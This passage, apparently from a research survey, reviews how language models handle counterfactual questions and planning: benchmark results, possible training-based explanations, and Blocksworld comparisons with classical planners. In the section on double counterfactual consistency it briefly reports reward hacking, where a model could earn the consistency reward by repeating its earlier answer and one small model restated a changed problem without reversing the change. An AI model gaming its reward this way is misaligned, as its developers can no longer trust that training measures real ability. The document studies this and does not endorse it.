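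| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 31.0 | 34.0 | 8 | 12 |

GPT-5.2, from late 2025, did worse than the much older GPT-4 Turbo. Geng and colleagues emphasise that it answered "conditional" when the case had a definite answer. In the button case, the reason it gave was that the machine might have an internal timer or a second trigger.

Hedging accounts for only 3 percentage points of the 12-point gap between the two models, or six of the 200 cases. Another 5 points come from "fatalism", which the researchers group with hedging as a form of paralysis under uncertainty, and 2 come from invented mechanisms. According to an appendix, GPT-5.2 answers "conditional" 92% of the time, but that can't be true of these 200 cases, because every "conditional" answer is either correct or a hedge, and those two categories make up only 74.5% of the total.

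The choice of cases might also have favoured the older model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the original cases, and those they rated poorly went back for revision. The answers in the resulting set may therefore have suited models of that generation.

Inventing a mechanism is nearly the opposite fault from hedging. A model that says Portland would certainly have won six titles has filled in the missing circumstances and treated its guess as part of the story, while a model that hedges about the button doesn't draw a conclusion that the story supports. In the loop problem, inventing a mechanism is like assuming that r is 3, and hedging is like insisting that r could be anything even after the output makes clear that it was 9. Telling a model to be more cautious might stop it from inventing circumstances, but it would probably make a model that already hedges worse.

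The two categories are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. The "invented" column is for mechanisms that the story doesn't support, but the benchmark's scoring instructions count any definite answer to a "conditional" case as invented. The column could therefore include careless answers that invent no mechanism.

Whether a hedge is a mistake also depends on convention. The story about Bob doesn't include a description of how the machine works, so "valid" is correct only if the reader assumes, as people normally do, that a timer would have been mentioned if there were one. GPT-5.2 didn't follow that convention, but its answer doesn't show that it was unable to work out what would have happened if the button hadn't been pressed.

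### Open questions with no single answer

Many "what if" questions have no answer key. A good answer to "What if smartphones had never caught on?" could discuss slower growth of the mobile internet, rival gadgets or different ways of arranging to meet friends. *The Illusion of What If* introduces WhatIfBench, a set of 220 such questions from websites including Quora, the *What If?* series by the cartoonist behind *xkcd*, and a forum for alternate history. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 combine the two.

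The researchers score each answer in two ways and average the results. For the first score, GPT-5.4 breaks the answer into claims and draws a graph with arrows for the links between them. It then checks whether the answer clearly states each causal link, and the score is the percentage of causal links that are clearly stated. For the second, GPT-5.4 marks the answer from 1 to 10 on each point of a rubric written for that question, with points such as keeping to the premise, explaining the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty.

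GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100 (65.94 for the graph and 63.31 for the rubric). Claude Opus 4.7 was second with 59.11, and GLM-5.1 was last of the six leading models with 51.99. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 40.80.

The researchers also classified the faults in answers that scored below 60. Of GPT-5.5's weak answers, 49.3% had causal gaps, meaning they claimed consequences without giving the steps leading to them, and 14.5% drifted from the premise. For the other five models, 59.9% to 70.3% of weak answers had causal gaps and 30.3% to 38.8% drifted.

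Drifting from the premise is the fault most similar to the override failures on the Paris question. GPT-5.5 seems to have rarely drifted. The percentages for its faults are all consistent with a total of 69 weak answers. If that total is right, about 10 of its 220 answers were both weak and off the premise. Its most common fault was an incomplete explanation.

### What the WhatIfBench score measures

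The judge, GPT-5.4, might have favoured GPT-5.5 because both come from OpenAI. Repeating the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge gave the same ranking of the six models and a slightly higher score for GPT-5.5, 65.06. The automatic scores also agreed fairly well with human scores. For the final score, the correlation was 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human scorers.

The researchers acknowledge that the graph score has a more basic limitation. It measures whether an answer states its causal links clearly, not whether those links are true. An answer that explained step by step how a world without smartphones would have run out of copper could get a full graph score, because only the rubric penalises factual errors.

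A perfect answer also might not score 100 for its graph. Human auditors found that between 88.7% and 92.3% of the arrows in the graphs were valid. If GPT-5.4, the judge, draws an arrow that the answer didn't imply and then rejects it as unsupported, the answer loses marks because of the judge's mistake.

The rubrics sometimes include requirements that are not in the question. In one question, the United States had female combat pilots in the Second World War. The researchers print an answer that discusses pilot shortages, resistance from military leaders, public reaction to women's deaths in combat and the effect on women's rights after the war. It averaged 5 out of 10. Its lowest mark, a 3, was for failing to explain what earlier change in American history would have led the military to accept women.

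In Pearl's terms, that criterion penalises the model for treating the premise as an intervention, which needs no account of how the change came about. The question's wording encourages this reading. Writers of alternate history expect a plausible "point of divergence", so the criterion is reasonable for the genre, but an answer can follow the premise faithfully and still lose marks. Another criterion required a comparison with the Soviet Union's female pilots, though the prompt had asked only for a careful and direct answer.

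GPT-5.5 scored about the same when asked for longer answers (65.21) as when asked for shorter ones (65.58). The style of reasoning mattered more than length, at least for the graph score. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.5's graph score was 72.77 on science questions and 57.38 on history and society. With a prompt that guided it through causal reasoning, the scores were 63.98 and 68.32. Because the order reversed, the higher science score under the standard prompt may not mean that GPT-5.5 understands physical causes better than social ones. The causal prompt raised its overall score by less than 3 points, to 67.25.

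The benchmark's most important omission is a set of matched factual questions. Without them, GPT-5.5's score of 64.62 on WhatIfBench doesn't show that counterfactual reasoning makes the task hard. Models might also leave gaps when they explain why the United States barred women from combat flying or how smartphones spread. If GPT-5.5 scored about 65 on questions like those, its WhatIfBench score would reflect the difficulty of writing a complete causal explanation, with no added difficulty from the false premise. If it scored 90, the false premise would probably be the reason for its lower score on WhatIfBench.

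One result in the paper's appendix suggests that WhatIfBench scores reflect general ability. The researchers compared how the six models ranked on WhatIfBench and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many kinds of test. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.37 for CounterBench and 0.09 for IfQA. The researchers take this to mean that the three benchmarks capture different abilities. Six models are too few to be sure, but WhatIfBench scores are weak evidence of a separate skill in reasoning about what didn't happen, because they rank the models almost exactly as the general index does.

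## How training could produce these failures

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for failures on counterfactual questions. One is that training text mostly describes what happened and rarely what would have happened. Another is that next-word prediction favours probable answers, even when the correct answer is improbable. A third is that models may never learn to look ahead because training always shows them the correct earlier words. Finally, the later training that makes models helpful and accurate may teach them to rely on stored facts over the prompt.

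The way to fix these failures depends on whether they come from the training data or from the objective, which is the score that training is meant to improve. In pretraining, that score measures how well the model predicts the next word. Better examples should repair a failure that comes only from the data, even if the objective stays the same, but more examples of the same kind won't help if the failure comes from the objective.

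The shortage of counterfactual text is a problem only with the training data. The pull towards probable answers and the failure to look ahead are problems with the training objective, although the data affect how much harm the objective does. Later training could cause problems through its data or its objective.

### Text that records only what happened

In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that training covers only a "factual" region of the questions a user could ask. Training text might contain the question "Is 6 divisible by 2?" with the answer "yes". But a user could write, "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" The model has to recognise that the premise changes the situation, then work out what follows.

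Lin and colleagues express this in notation from medical statistics. A patient either receives a treatment or doesn't, so nobody observes what would have happened to that patient otherwise. They write T = 0 for a factual question, T = 1 for a counterfactual one and Z for the rest of the question's content. A model trained only on examples with T = 0 can learn the answers to factual questions, but its data don't determine the answers to counterfactual ones.

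The comparison with patients is imperfect because anyone can write down a counterfactual question with its answer, whereas nobody can observe the result of a treatment that a patient never had. Textbooks contain sums in base 9 and proofs that start by supposing something false, and novelists work out the consequences of invented premises. Training text therefore contains examples with T = 1, though they are probably much rarer and cover few of the possible premises. The question about 6 is also a poor example. The intended answer is presumably "no", since 2 is the only even prime, but a reader could keep the fact that 6 = 2 × 3 and answer "yes".

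*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) begins with the theorem that data from one of Pearl's levels almost always leave questions at higher levels undetermined. The paper's example is a correlation across countries between chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates per head. An equation in which chocolate produces laureates fits the figures reasonably well, and so does a pair of equations in which national wealth increases both. Only the first predicts more laureates if a government hands out free chocolate, and more figures of the same kind can't show which is right.

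Zečević and colleagues point out that a language model can still learn causal facts from text, despite this apparent limit on models of any size, because text also states those facts. A scientist might infer from many measurements that temperature falls with altitude, whereas a language model can learn this from an encyclopedia. The researchers conjecture that when models answer causal questions correctly, they are repeating patterns among such statements, and are therefore "causal parrots".

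The theorem limits what anyone can infer from data without causal assumptions, so it doesn't explain failures on the many test questions that supply those assumptions. A prompt in *Executable Counterfactuals* contains the whole program, which gives the mechanism, so the model has to infer only a hidden number. The Paris question doesn't require inferring causes from data.

The conjecture about parrots predicts that models will answer causal questions when their training text contains the answer and fail on newly invented ones. By 2025, however, o4-mini gave exactly the right answer to most questions about newly generated programs with one hidden number, and it can't have read those answers. It may have read about the general procedure, but applying a general procedure to a new case is much of what people mean by reasoning.

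Miller and colleagues tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn abduction from examples. Each training sequence listed pairs of numbers, x and y, related by y = βx + u. The slope β was the same throughout a sequence but differed between sequences, while u differed for every pair. After these pairs came a reference to one of them, a new value of x, and the value y would have had with that x. To predict this value, the network had to estimate β from all the pairs and reuse the chosen pair's u.

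A 12-layer transformer came close to the lowest possible error on new sequences once it had seen enough pairs. A version without attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, did not improve when it saw more pairs. Three older types of network also learned the task but made larger errors. Depth helped the transformers, with eight layers of one attention unit each doing better than a single layer of eight. More varied training sequences also reduced errors, including on test sequences from a different distribution.

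These results show that a transformer can learn to carry over a case's hidden circumstances. They don't show that it would learn this from ordinary text, because every training sequence ended with the correct counterfactual answer. Miller and colleagues supplied the kind of example that Lin and colleagues consider missing. A shortage of such examples, in number or variety, remains a plausible cause of failure, but nobody has shown that text in general contains too few.

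### A pull towards probable answers

Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that training on this task affects how models perform on very different tasks. They tested five models, including GPT-4, on tasks such as decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were probable English sentences, but only 13% when they were improbable ones. This probability should not matter, because a coded message has only one correct decoding.

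Bayes' rule explains how this could happen. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). For a cipher, P(input | output) measures how well a possible decoding fits the coded message, and P(output) measures how common that decoding is as text. Wrong decodings have a fit of zero, however common they are, if the model has mastered the cipher, but otherwise they keep some probability. Suppose the correct decoding fits 100 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times more common as text. The model will then assign the wrong one ten times the probability of the correct one.

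GPT-4 made errors of this kind, such as decoding "chanted" as "changed" in the message "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons".

The same reasoning predicts difficulty with rare tasks, because a model that has seen few examples of a task will judge the fit less accurately. GPT-4 did much better with rot-13, which people use on internet forums to hide spoilers, than with rot-12, which is no harder but rare. Models' advantage in the common number bases, 8 and 16, is consistent with this pattern. McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable cases are harder for models, not that models can't do them. In most of their experiments, they asked for an answer without a chain of thought.

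In the Paris question, "France" is far more common than "Italy" in text about the Eiffel Tower, so a model that gives the premise too little weight will answer "France". If this explanation is right, wrong answers should usually be the familiar ones. The puzzle results partly support this, since o1 often repeated the solution to the original puzzle. But Tighidet and colleagues found that most wrong answers about altered documents were not the real-world answer, and a pull towards that answer can't explain those errors.

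McCoy and colleagues also note that objectives other than next-word prediction would have these effects. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how common a sentence is, and any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks. The difficulty with rare tasks therefore comes from the data as much as from the objective. A model that had seen as much rot-12 as rot-13 would presumably decode both equally well.

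Reasoning models provide a test, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not the text is probable. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments on o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher still fell from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable.

The gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed for o1-preview. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters. Scores that high can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It was also better at rot-13 than at rot-12 when the messages were less probable.

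As further evidence, the model wrote far more reasoning before answering for the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than for the common versions, although its accuracy was almost the same. The lengths were similar for the other three pairs of tasks.

OpenAI has not described o1's training in detail, but it probably included a lot of next-word prediction, so the explanation predicts some remaining sensitivity to probability. The researchers suggest that this sensitivity could arise while the model writes its chain of thought, or when it chooses between lines of reasoning. Their results are from 2024 and don't show how strong the effect is in current models.

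### Learning with the answer in view

During pretraining, a model predicts each word from the correct earlier words, even where it would have chosen different ones itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that it can prevent a model from learning to look ahead. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a case where the model never learns the plan. This differs from the more familiar complaint that small errors accumulate as a model writes. If each word has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-word answer has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. A model that fails this way may have learned a good plan and made a mistake while carrying it out, in which case checking and correcting its work could help.

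Their task uses a "path-star" graph, in which several separate paths lead outwards from a central point. The model receives the links in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. Suppose the start is 5, the goal is 17 and these are the paths:

- 5 → 12 → 8 → 30
- 5 → 41 → 3 → 17
- 5 → 26 → 9 → 22

The answer is 5, 41, 3, 17. It is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, 17. The only link into 17 comes from 3, the only link into 3 comes from 41, and 41 is next to the start. Teacher forcing trains the model on three predictions, one for each number after the 5.

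1. Given 5, it has to predict 41. Three links lead out of 5, so it can only guess unless it has worked out which path ends at 17.
2. Given 5 and 41, it has to predict 3. Only one link leads out of 41, so it can look up the answer without considering the goal.
3. Given 5, 41 and 3, it has to predict 17. It can look this up in the same way.

The lookup is easy to learn, and it always works in training because the training text contains 41 whether or not the model would have chosen it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's facial expressions.

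Once the model has learned the lookup, the first move is the only prediction left that could train it to trace a path backwards. This prediction provides a poor training signal because even one wrong step in the trace leads to the wrong path, leaving the model's guess no better than before. If the model could carry out each of five steps in ten different ways, there would be 100,000 combinations, and only one of them would improve its predictions.

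The researchers trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 graphs. The models learned the training examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new graphs of the same shape (50% with two paths, 20% with five). To confirm that the models were using the lookup, the researchers supplied a random first move. The models then followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exceptions were graphs with very many paths, which were hard to train on at all.

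Reversing the answer solved the problem. If the model writes the path from the goal back to the start, every move is a lookup, and even models without pretraining learned to do this. The researchers also tried hiding the earlier part of the answer during training, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most it made the task too hard to learn even on the training examples.

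Other changes to the training objective have since done better. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that transformers trained to predict several tokens ahead solved graphs with two five-node paths. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), models trained to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token solved close to 100% of the graphs at every size tested. The same paper found that objectives that required predicting several tokens at once made models worse at predicting the next one.

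Results like these seem to show that the training objective causes the failure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) concludes this because the failure persists with plenty of data. But Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that ordinary next-word training can succeed if the examples change. Frydenlund reproduced the failure on graphs of only nine nodes, then removed it in several ways, including training on paths of different lengths, putting the goal at a random point on the path during training, and training on branching trees before testing on path-star graphs.

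The lookup remained possible in some of these versions, so it can't be the whole cause of the failure. Frydenlund argues that the successful changes all give the model practice on smaller parts of the problem, while the original task offers only the full-length problem. When the goal is two links from the start, the model needs to trace back only one link to find the right first move, and it can build on that for longer paths.

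Another of Frydenlund's experiments suggests that the difficulty lies in reconstructing a path rather than choosing between paths. Before answering, the models had to write out which first node belonged with which end node. They learned to list the first nodes or the end nodes correctly but usually failed to match them, although matching only requires following a path from a known point. Frydenlund draws the same conclusion and questions whether the task tests planning at all.

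None of Frydenlund's methods worked well on longer or more numerous paths, so the task is learnable only on a small scale so far. But changing either the objective or the examples can remove the failure, so neither is the sole cause.

A chain of thought should help, because a model could trace the path backwards before answering. Frydenlund's models learned this easily when the training examples showed the reverse order, but not when they could write the nodes in any order. These were tiny networks with no knowledge of language, and a large reasoning model may well discover the method without being shown it.

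The path-star task does little to explain the failures on false premises. A model comparing paths has to consider where each would lead, which is a hypothetical question, but nothing in the graph contradicts a stored fact, so the task can't explain why a model answers "France" to the Paris question. The task is more relevant when an early word depends on a later one. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that an author has to settle a backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve, and that teacher forcing would hide this from a model, but they did not test the idea on stories.

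### Later training and trust in the prompt

Yamin and colleagues suggest that training for factual accuracy contributed to GPT-5's near-chance result on premises that contradict common knowledge. Developers discourage speculation and reward answers that agree with known facts. A model trained this way could learn to answer from a stored fact even when the user asks it to suppose otherwise.

Their evidence comes from comparing two kinds of model. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did worst when a premise contradicted common knowledge, and their answers were inconsistent, sometimes following the stored fact and sometimes the premise. The researchers also trained small networks without any factuality training, and these relied too much on the premise, applying it even where it was irrelevant. But the small networks also differed from GPT-5 in size, data and almost everything else. A better test would compare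 a single model before and after factuality training.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) came closer to this in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, although they studied instruction tuning in general, which trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. They measured how far models relied on the prompt when it conflicted with parametric knowledge. Reliance on the prompt rose at first, as expected, but then fell as training continued. The decline began quite early, and scores on standard benchmarks kept rising throughout it, so a developer who looked only at those benchmarks would not notice the loss.

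One plausible cause is that the prompt in a training example often agrees with what the model has already learned. The model can then produce the right response from memory, so training doesn't encourage it to use the prompt. Examples in which only the prompt contains the answer would train the model to rely on the prompt.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that instruction tuning can weaken a model's use of information from the user. They link the loss to the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's messages from the model's. Training examples whose responses depend on the user's text seem to be scarce. The 2024 version of the paper reports that such examples were rare in all three instruction datasets examined. When they marked these examples with a special token, models learned to pay more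 attention to the user's text whenever the token appeared.

These two studies suggest that the failures come from the training data, because instruction tuning normally keeps the next-word objective and changes only the text. The conjecture about factuality training also concerns the objective, because that training rewards answers that agree with known facts.

Both studies are about information that users supply, such as a document, and a model might treat an explicit "suppose" differently. Whether later training does harm depends on which answers it rewards. Reasoning models get much of their ability from later training, and by early 2025 they had lost most of the belief bias that other models showed on syllogisms.

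### Adding counterfactual examples

If a shortage of examples causes these failures, training on more examples should help. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 counterfactual examples with written reasoning. Its accuracy rose to about 90% when the premise added something new, compared with 60% to 75% for models without this training. When the premise contradicted common knowledge, accuracy barely improved.

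Their small transformers allowed a more controlled test. The researchers generated an artificial world of entities and relations, with one token for each. They trained the networks on all the single facts and some of the two-step conclusions, until the networks could derive conclusions they had not seen. They then continued training on equal numbers of three kinds of counterfactual question. In everyday terms, these were:

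- The premise changes the first step, as in "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?"
- The premise changes the second step, as in the original Paris question.
- The premise is irrelevant, as in the question about New York and the Eiffel Tower.

The networks soon learned to repeat the entity that the premise introduced. This gives the right answer when the premise changes the second step ("Italy"), but not when it changes the first, because the answer is then "Spanish" and not "Spain". Accuracy then fell on one of the two kinds of question where the premise matters, but it is unclear which, because two different plots in the paper have the same label. Accuracy on questions with irrelevant premises stayed low throughout, even though these questions made up a third of the training examples.

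Further training can make a network forget what it learned before, so the researchers tested whether forgetting caused the failure. They trained the same networks to write out both steps of ordinary factual questions, which was also a new format. The networks reached 100%, so a change of format can't explain the failure.

When the researchers instead mixed the counterfactual examples into the first stage of training, accuracy approached 100% even on the kind of question the network did worst on. Marking these examples with a special token made learning faster but was not necessary.

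Both experiments used the same networks and next-word objective, so the objective does not prevent a model from learning when to apply a premise on this task. It is less clear whether the examples have to come early, because the networks in the successful version kept training on ordinary facts alongside the counterfactual questions. A later stage that mixed in ordinary facts might also have worked, but the paper doesn't include one. Yamin and colleagues also warn that counterfactual examples in pretraining can harm performance on factual questions.

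### Imitating solutions or being right

*Executable Counterfactuals* comes closest to testing the objective separately. The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on programs with simple conditions and a hidden number. In supervised training, the models learned to imitate a stronger reasoning model's written solutions word by word. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own solutions and were rewarded when the final list of answers was exactly right. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

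| Exactly right (%) | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple conditions (as in training) | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Nested conditions | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Three hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| Loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Both methods greatly improved performance on the kind of program the model had practised. Reinforcement learning carried over better to other kinds, and it also improved performance on arithmetic word problems, while supervised training did not. The researchers write that supervised training mostly did harm when the problem's structure was new. Their own results are better than this suggests, since models of all three sizes improved on programs with three hidden numbers after supervised training.

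Reinforcement learning did not always outperform supervised training. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 44.4% of the simple conditions right after supervised training but only 20.2% after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 8.1% on loops, still far below the 63.1% scored by the model whose solutions served as examples.

The path-star argument may explain the difference. In supervised training, the model sees the correct earlier steps of each solution, so it could learn to continue a good solution without learning to begin one. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own steps and gets no reward if they lead to a wrong answer. But the researchers did not test for such a shortcut, and imitation may instead have taught habits that suited only the programs used in training. The two methods also differed in both text and objective, because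 the supervised model learned from another model's solutions.

### Changing a premise and changing it back

Lin and colleagues propose a remedy called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers the new version, then reverses the change and answers again. The first and third answers should agree, and checking this doesn't require having the correct counterfactual answers.

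The check can serve as a training reward or as a filter, where the model tries again until the two answers match, which took about four attempts on average. On altered school mathematics problems, both uses improved the scores of most of the small open models in the study. On altered programming problems, the Llama models improved but the Phi and Qwen models got worse. On the original mathematics problems, the method gave little or no improvement over worked examples alone.

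A model rewarded for passing this check can see its first answer when it writes the third, so it can earn the reward by repeating that answer. Lin and colleagues had to stop training early to prevent this. After five rounds of training, one small model changed a problem and then restated it instead of reversing the change.

A deeper weakness is that the check ignores the middle answer, the counterfactual one. A model that disregards the premise of the Paris question would answer "France" before the premise is introduced, while it applies, and after it is withdrawn, so it would pass the check despite making the mistake the method is meant to catch.

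Even so, the filter helps explain the failures, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a model answers more altered problems correctly after filtering, it could already solve some of the problems it got wrong on a single attempt. Training had given it at least part of the ability, contrary to the argument that models can't generalise to counterfactual questions they have never seen. It is uncertain how much of the gain depends on reversing the change. Lin and colleagues compared the filter with single answers, with and without worked examples, but not with the most common of several answers. Taking the most common answer might have removed many of the same errors.

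## Whether language models plan

People who disagree about whether language models plan are often arguing about different claims. One claim is that a model can produce a valid plan, a list of actions that would achieve a goal. Anyone can check this by carrying out the actions. Another is that a model plans ahead internally as it writes, for instance by choosing a rhyme before it begins the line that ends with it. A reasoning model might find a valid plan by writing out a long search, without looking far ahead at any one word, and a model that chooses its rhymes early might still be bad at planning deliveries.

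### A three-block problem

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. It has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a block on another, and unstack a block from the one below.

Suppose blocks A and B are on the table and C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan works:

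1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The order of the moves matters. Nothing is on B or C at the start, so a planner could put B on C first and achieve half of the goal. But C is still on A, so the hand would then have to take both blocks off to reach A. To avoid this, the planner has to work out what a move leads to before making it.

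Obfuscation replaces the meaningful names in a problem with arbitrary ones and leaves its structure unchanged. "Unstack C from A" might become "gorp x7 q2", and the prompt would define "gorp" only by the facts that must hold before the action and the facts the action changes. Unlike a switch to base 9, this changes no rules, so the same six actions, renamed, still solve the problem. Classical planners, which are programs that search through possible sequences of actions, do equally well on both versions because they never use the meanings of the names. A language model that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should do much worse on the obfuscated version.

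### Early failures on PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) introduced a benchmark of problems like these. Most claims about planning at the time were based on common-sense tasks, where a model might have been recalling a familiar plan instead of making one.

Two years later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The table gives some of the scores for prompts without a worked example.

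| Accuracy (%) | Blocksworld | Obfuscated Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | 0.8 |
| o1-mini | 56.6 | 19.1 |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 |

Even with a worked example in the prompt, the best score on the obfuscated problems for a model without reasoning training was only 4.3%, from GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 10% when told how to translate the obfuscated names back into ordinary Blocksworld. It solved about 35% of the ordinary problems, so it should have scored about the same on the obfuscated ones if it could translate each problem and then solve it.

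o1-preview was far better but still unreliable. Its score fell to 37.3% when the researchers used completely random strings as names. On 110 larger problems with their ordinary names, each needing at least 20 actions, it scored 23.6%. The researchers also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 of them as unsolvable and wrote out a full, necessarily wrong, plan for 54. A classical planner called Fast Downward solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

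### Frontier models and classical planners

These results are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems, and their comparison now includes models from 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. The domains include Blocksworld, transport problems and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The largest Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks, and some plans need more than 1,000 actions. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions.

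Each prompt contained a formal description of the problem, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls. The models could not run code or use other tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The three classical planners had 30 minutes for each problem.

| Problems solved, out of 360 | Original names | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
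| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu, the best planner. It was ahead in four domains and behind in the other four. Its biggest leads were in Childsnack (44 problems to 23) and Spanner (45 to 30), where the solutions repeat the same pattern of actions. It was furthest behind in Rovers, where it solved 16 problems to Maidu's 31. Someone who knew which of the three planners was best in each domain could have solved 253 problems with them. Overall, the best language model seems to have caught up with the best general-purpose planners, but it used far more computation. The planners run on one processor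 core and usually finish within seconds.

Obfuscation reduced the number of problems solved from 20 to zero for GPT-4.1, by 41% for DeepSeek-R1, by 26% for GPT-5 and by only 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meaningful names still help, but the best model depends on them much less than earlier ones did. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote considerably more reasoning on the obfuscated problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may explain some of its failures on them.

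A model could get around obfuscation by recognising the problem anyway. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning for this and found that the model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure but never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If recognition explained its success, obfuscation should have hurt it far more in the domains it didn't recognise. Instead, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

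The check could miss cases where Gemini recognised a domain, because Google's public interface returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, as Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. But in seven of the eight domains Gemini still solved at least 90% as many problems as before, which would be hard to explain by memory of the original names. In the eighth, Floortile, it solved 18 problems, down from 25.

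### Following a recipe

A valid plan doesn't show how a model found it. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method works for any number of blocks, and it happens to solve the three-block problem above in the fewest possible actions. A model can follow it without comparing possible futures.

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro's plans are the shortest possible as well as valid. They designed Blocksworld problems whose shortest plans are easy to calculate. In their main problems, each tower contains at most one block named in the goal. Clearing a block out of the way takes two actions (unstack it and put it down), and so does adding a block to the goal tower. In one problem, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks sit above block 3 and three above block 16, so the shortest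 plan has 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 22 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro produced shortest plans for some problems with over 100 goal blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at about 25. Gemini also found shortest plans when the researchers rewrote the problems as rules for moving the links of an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers, though it began to fail earlier, at around 90 goal blocks.

On the main set of problems with many goal blocks, Gemini solved about 58% but found the shortest plan for only 21%, so most of its valid plans were longer than necessary, although the paper describes them as strictly optimal. With two goal blocks in each tower, it still solved about 58% but found the shortest plan for only 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long.

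This pattern suggests that the model was following a recipe. In the main problems, the goal blocks don't get in each other's way, so a model can find the shortest plan by clearing each goal block and then building, without comparing alternatives. When two goal blocks are in the same tower, a good planner can sometimes save a move, but Gemini mostly didn't. The researchers think that Gemini simulates the problem step by step, because its reasoning grew steadily, by about 47 tokens for each action in the shortest plan, but they can't rule out that it repeatedly applies a pattern. Even so, a model that works out a suitable recipe from the unfamiliar rules of a graph is doing more than recalling solutions to block problems.

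### Tests that models still fail

Other recent papers report much worse results. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, took 40 small Blocksworld problems and gradually replaced the names of the actions and of the facts about blocks with meaningless ones. The share of valid plans was 67.5% with no names replaced, 62.5% with a quarter replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three-quarters and 40.0% with all of them. The extra failures came from malformed actions and actions that the rules didn't allow at that point, and the model never refused to answer.

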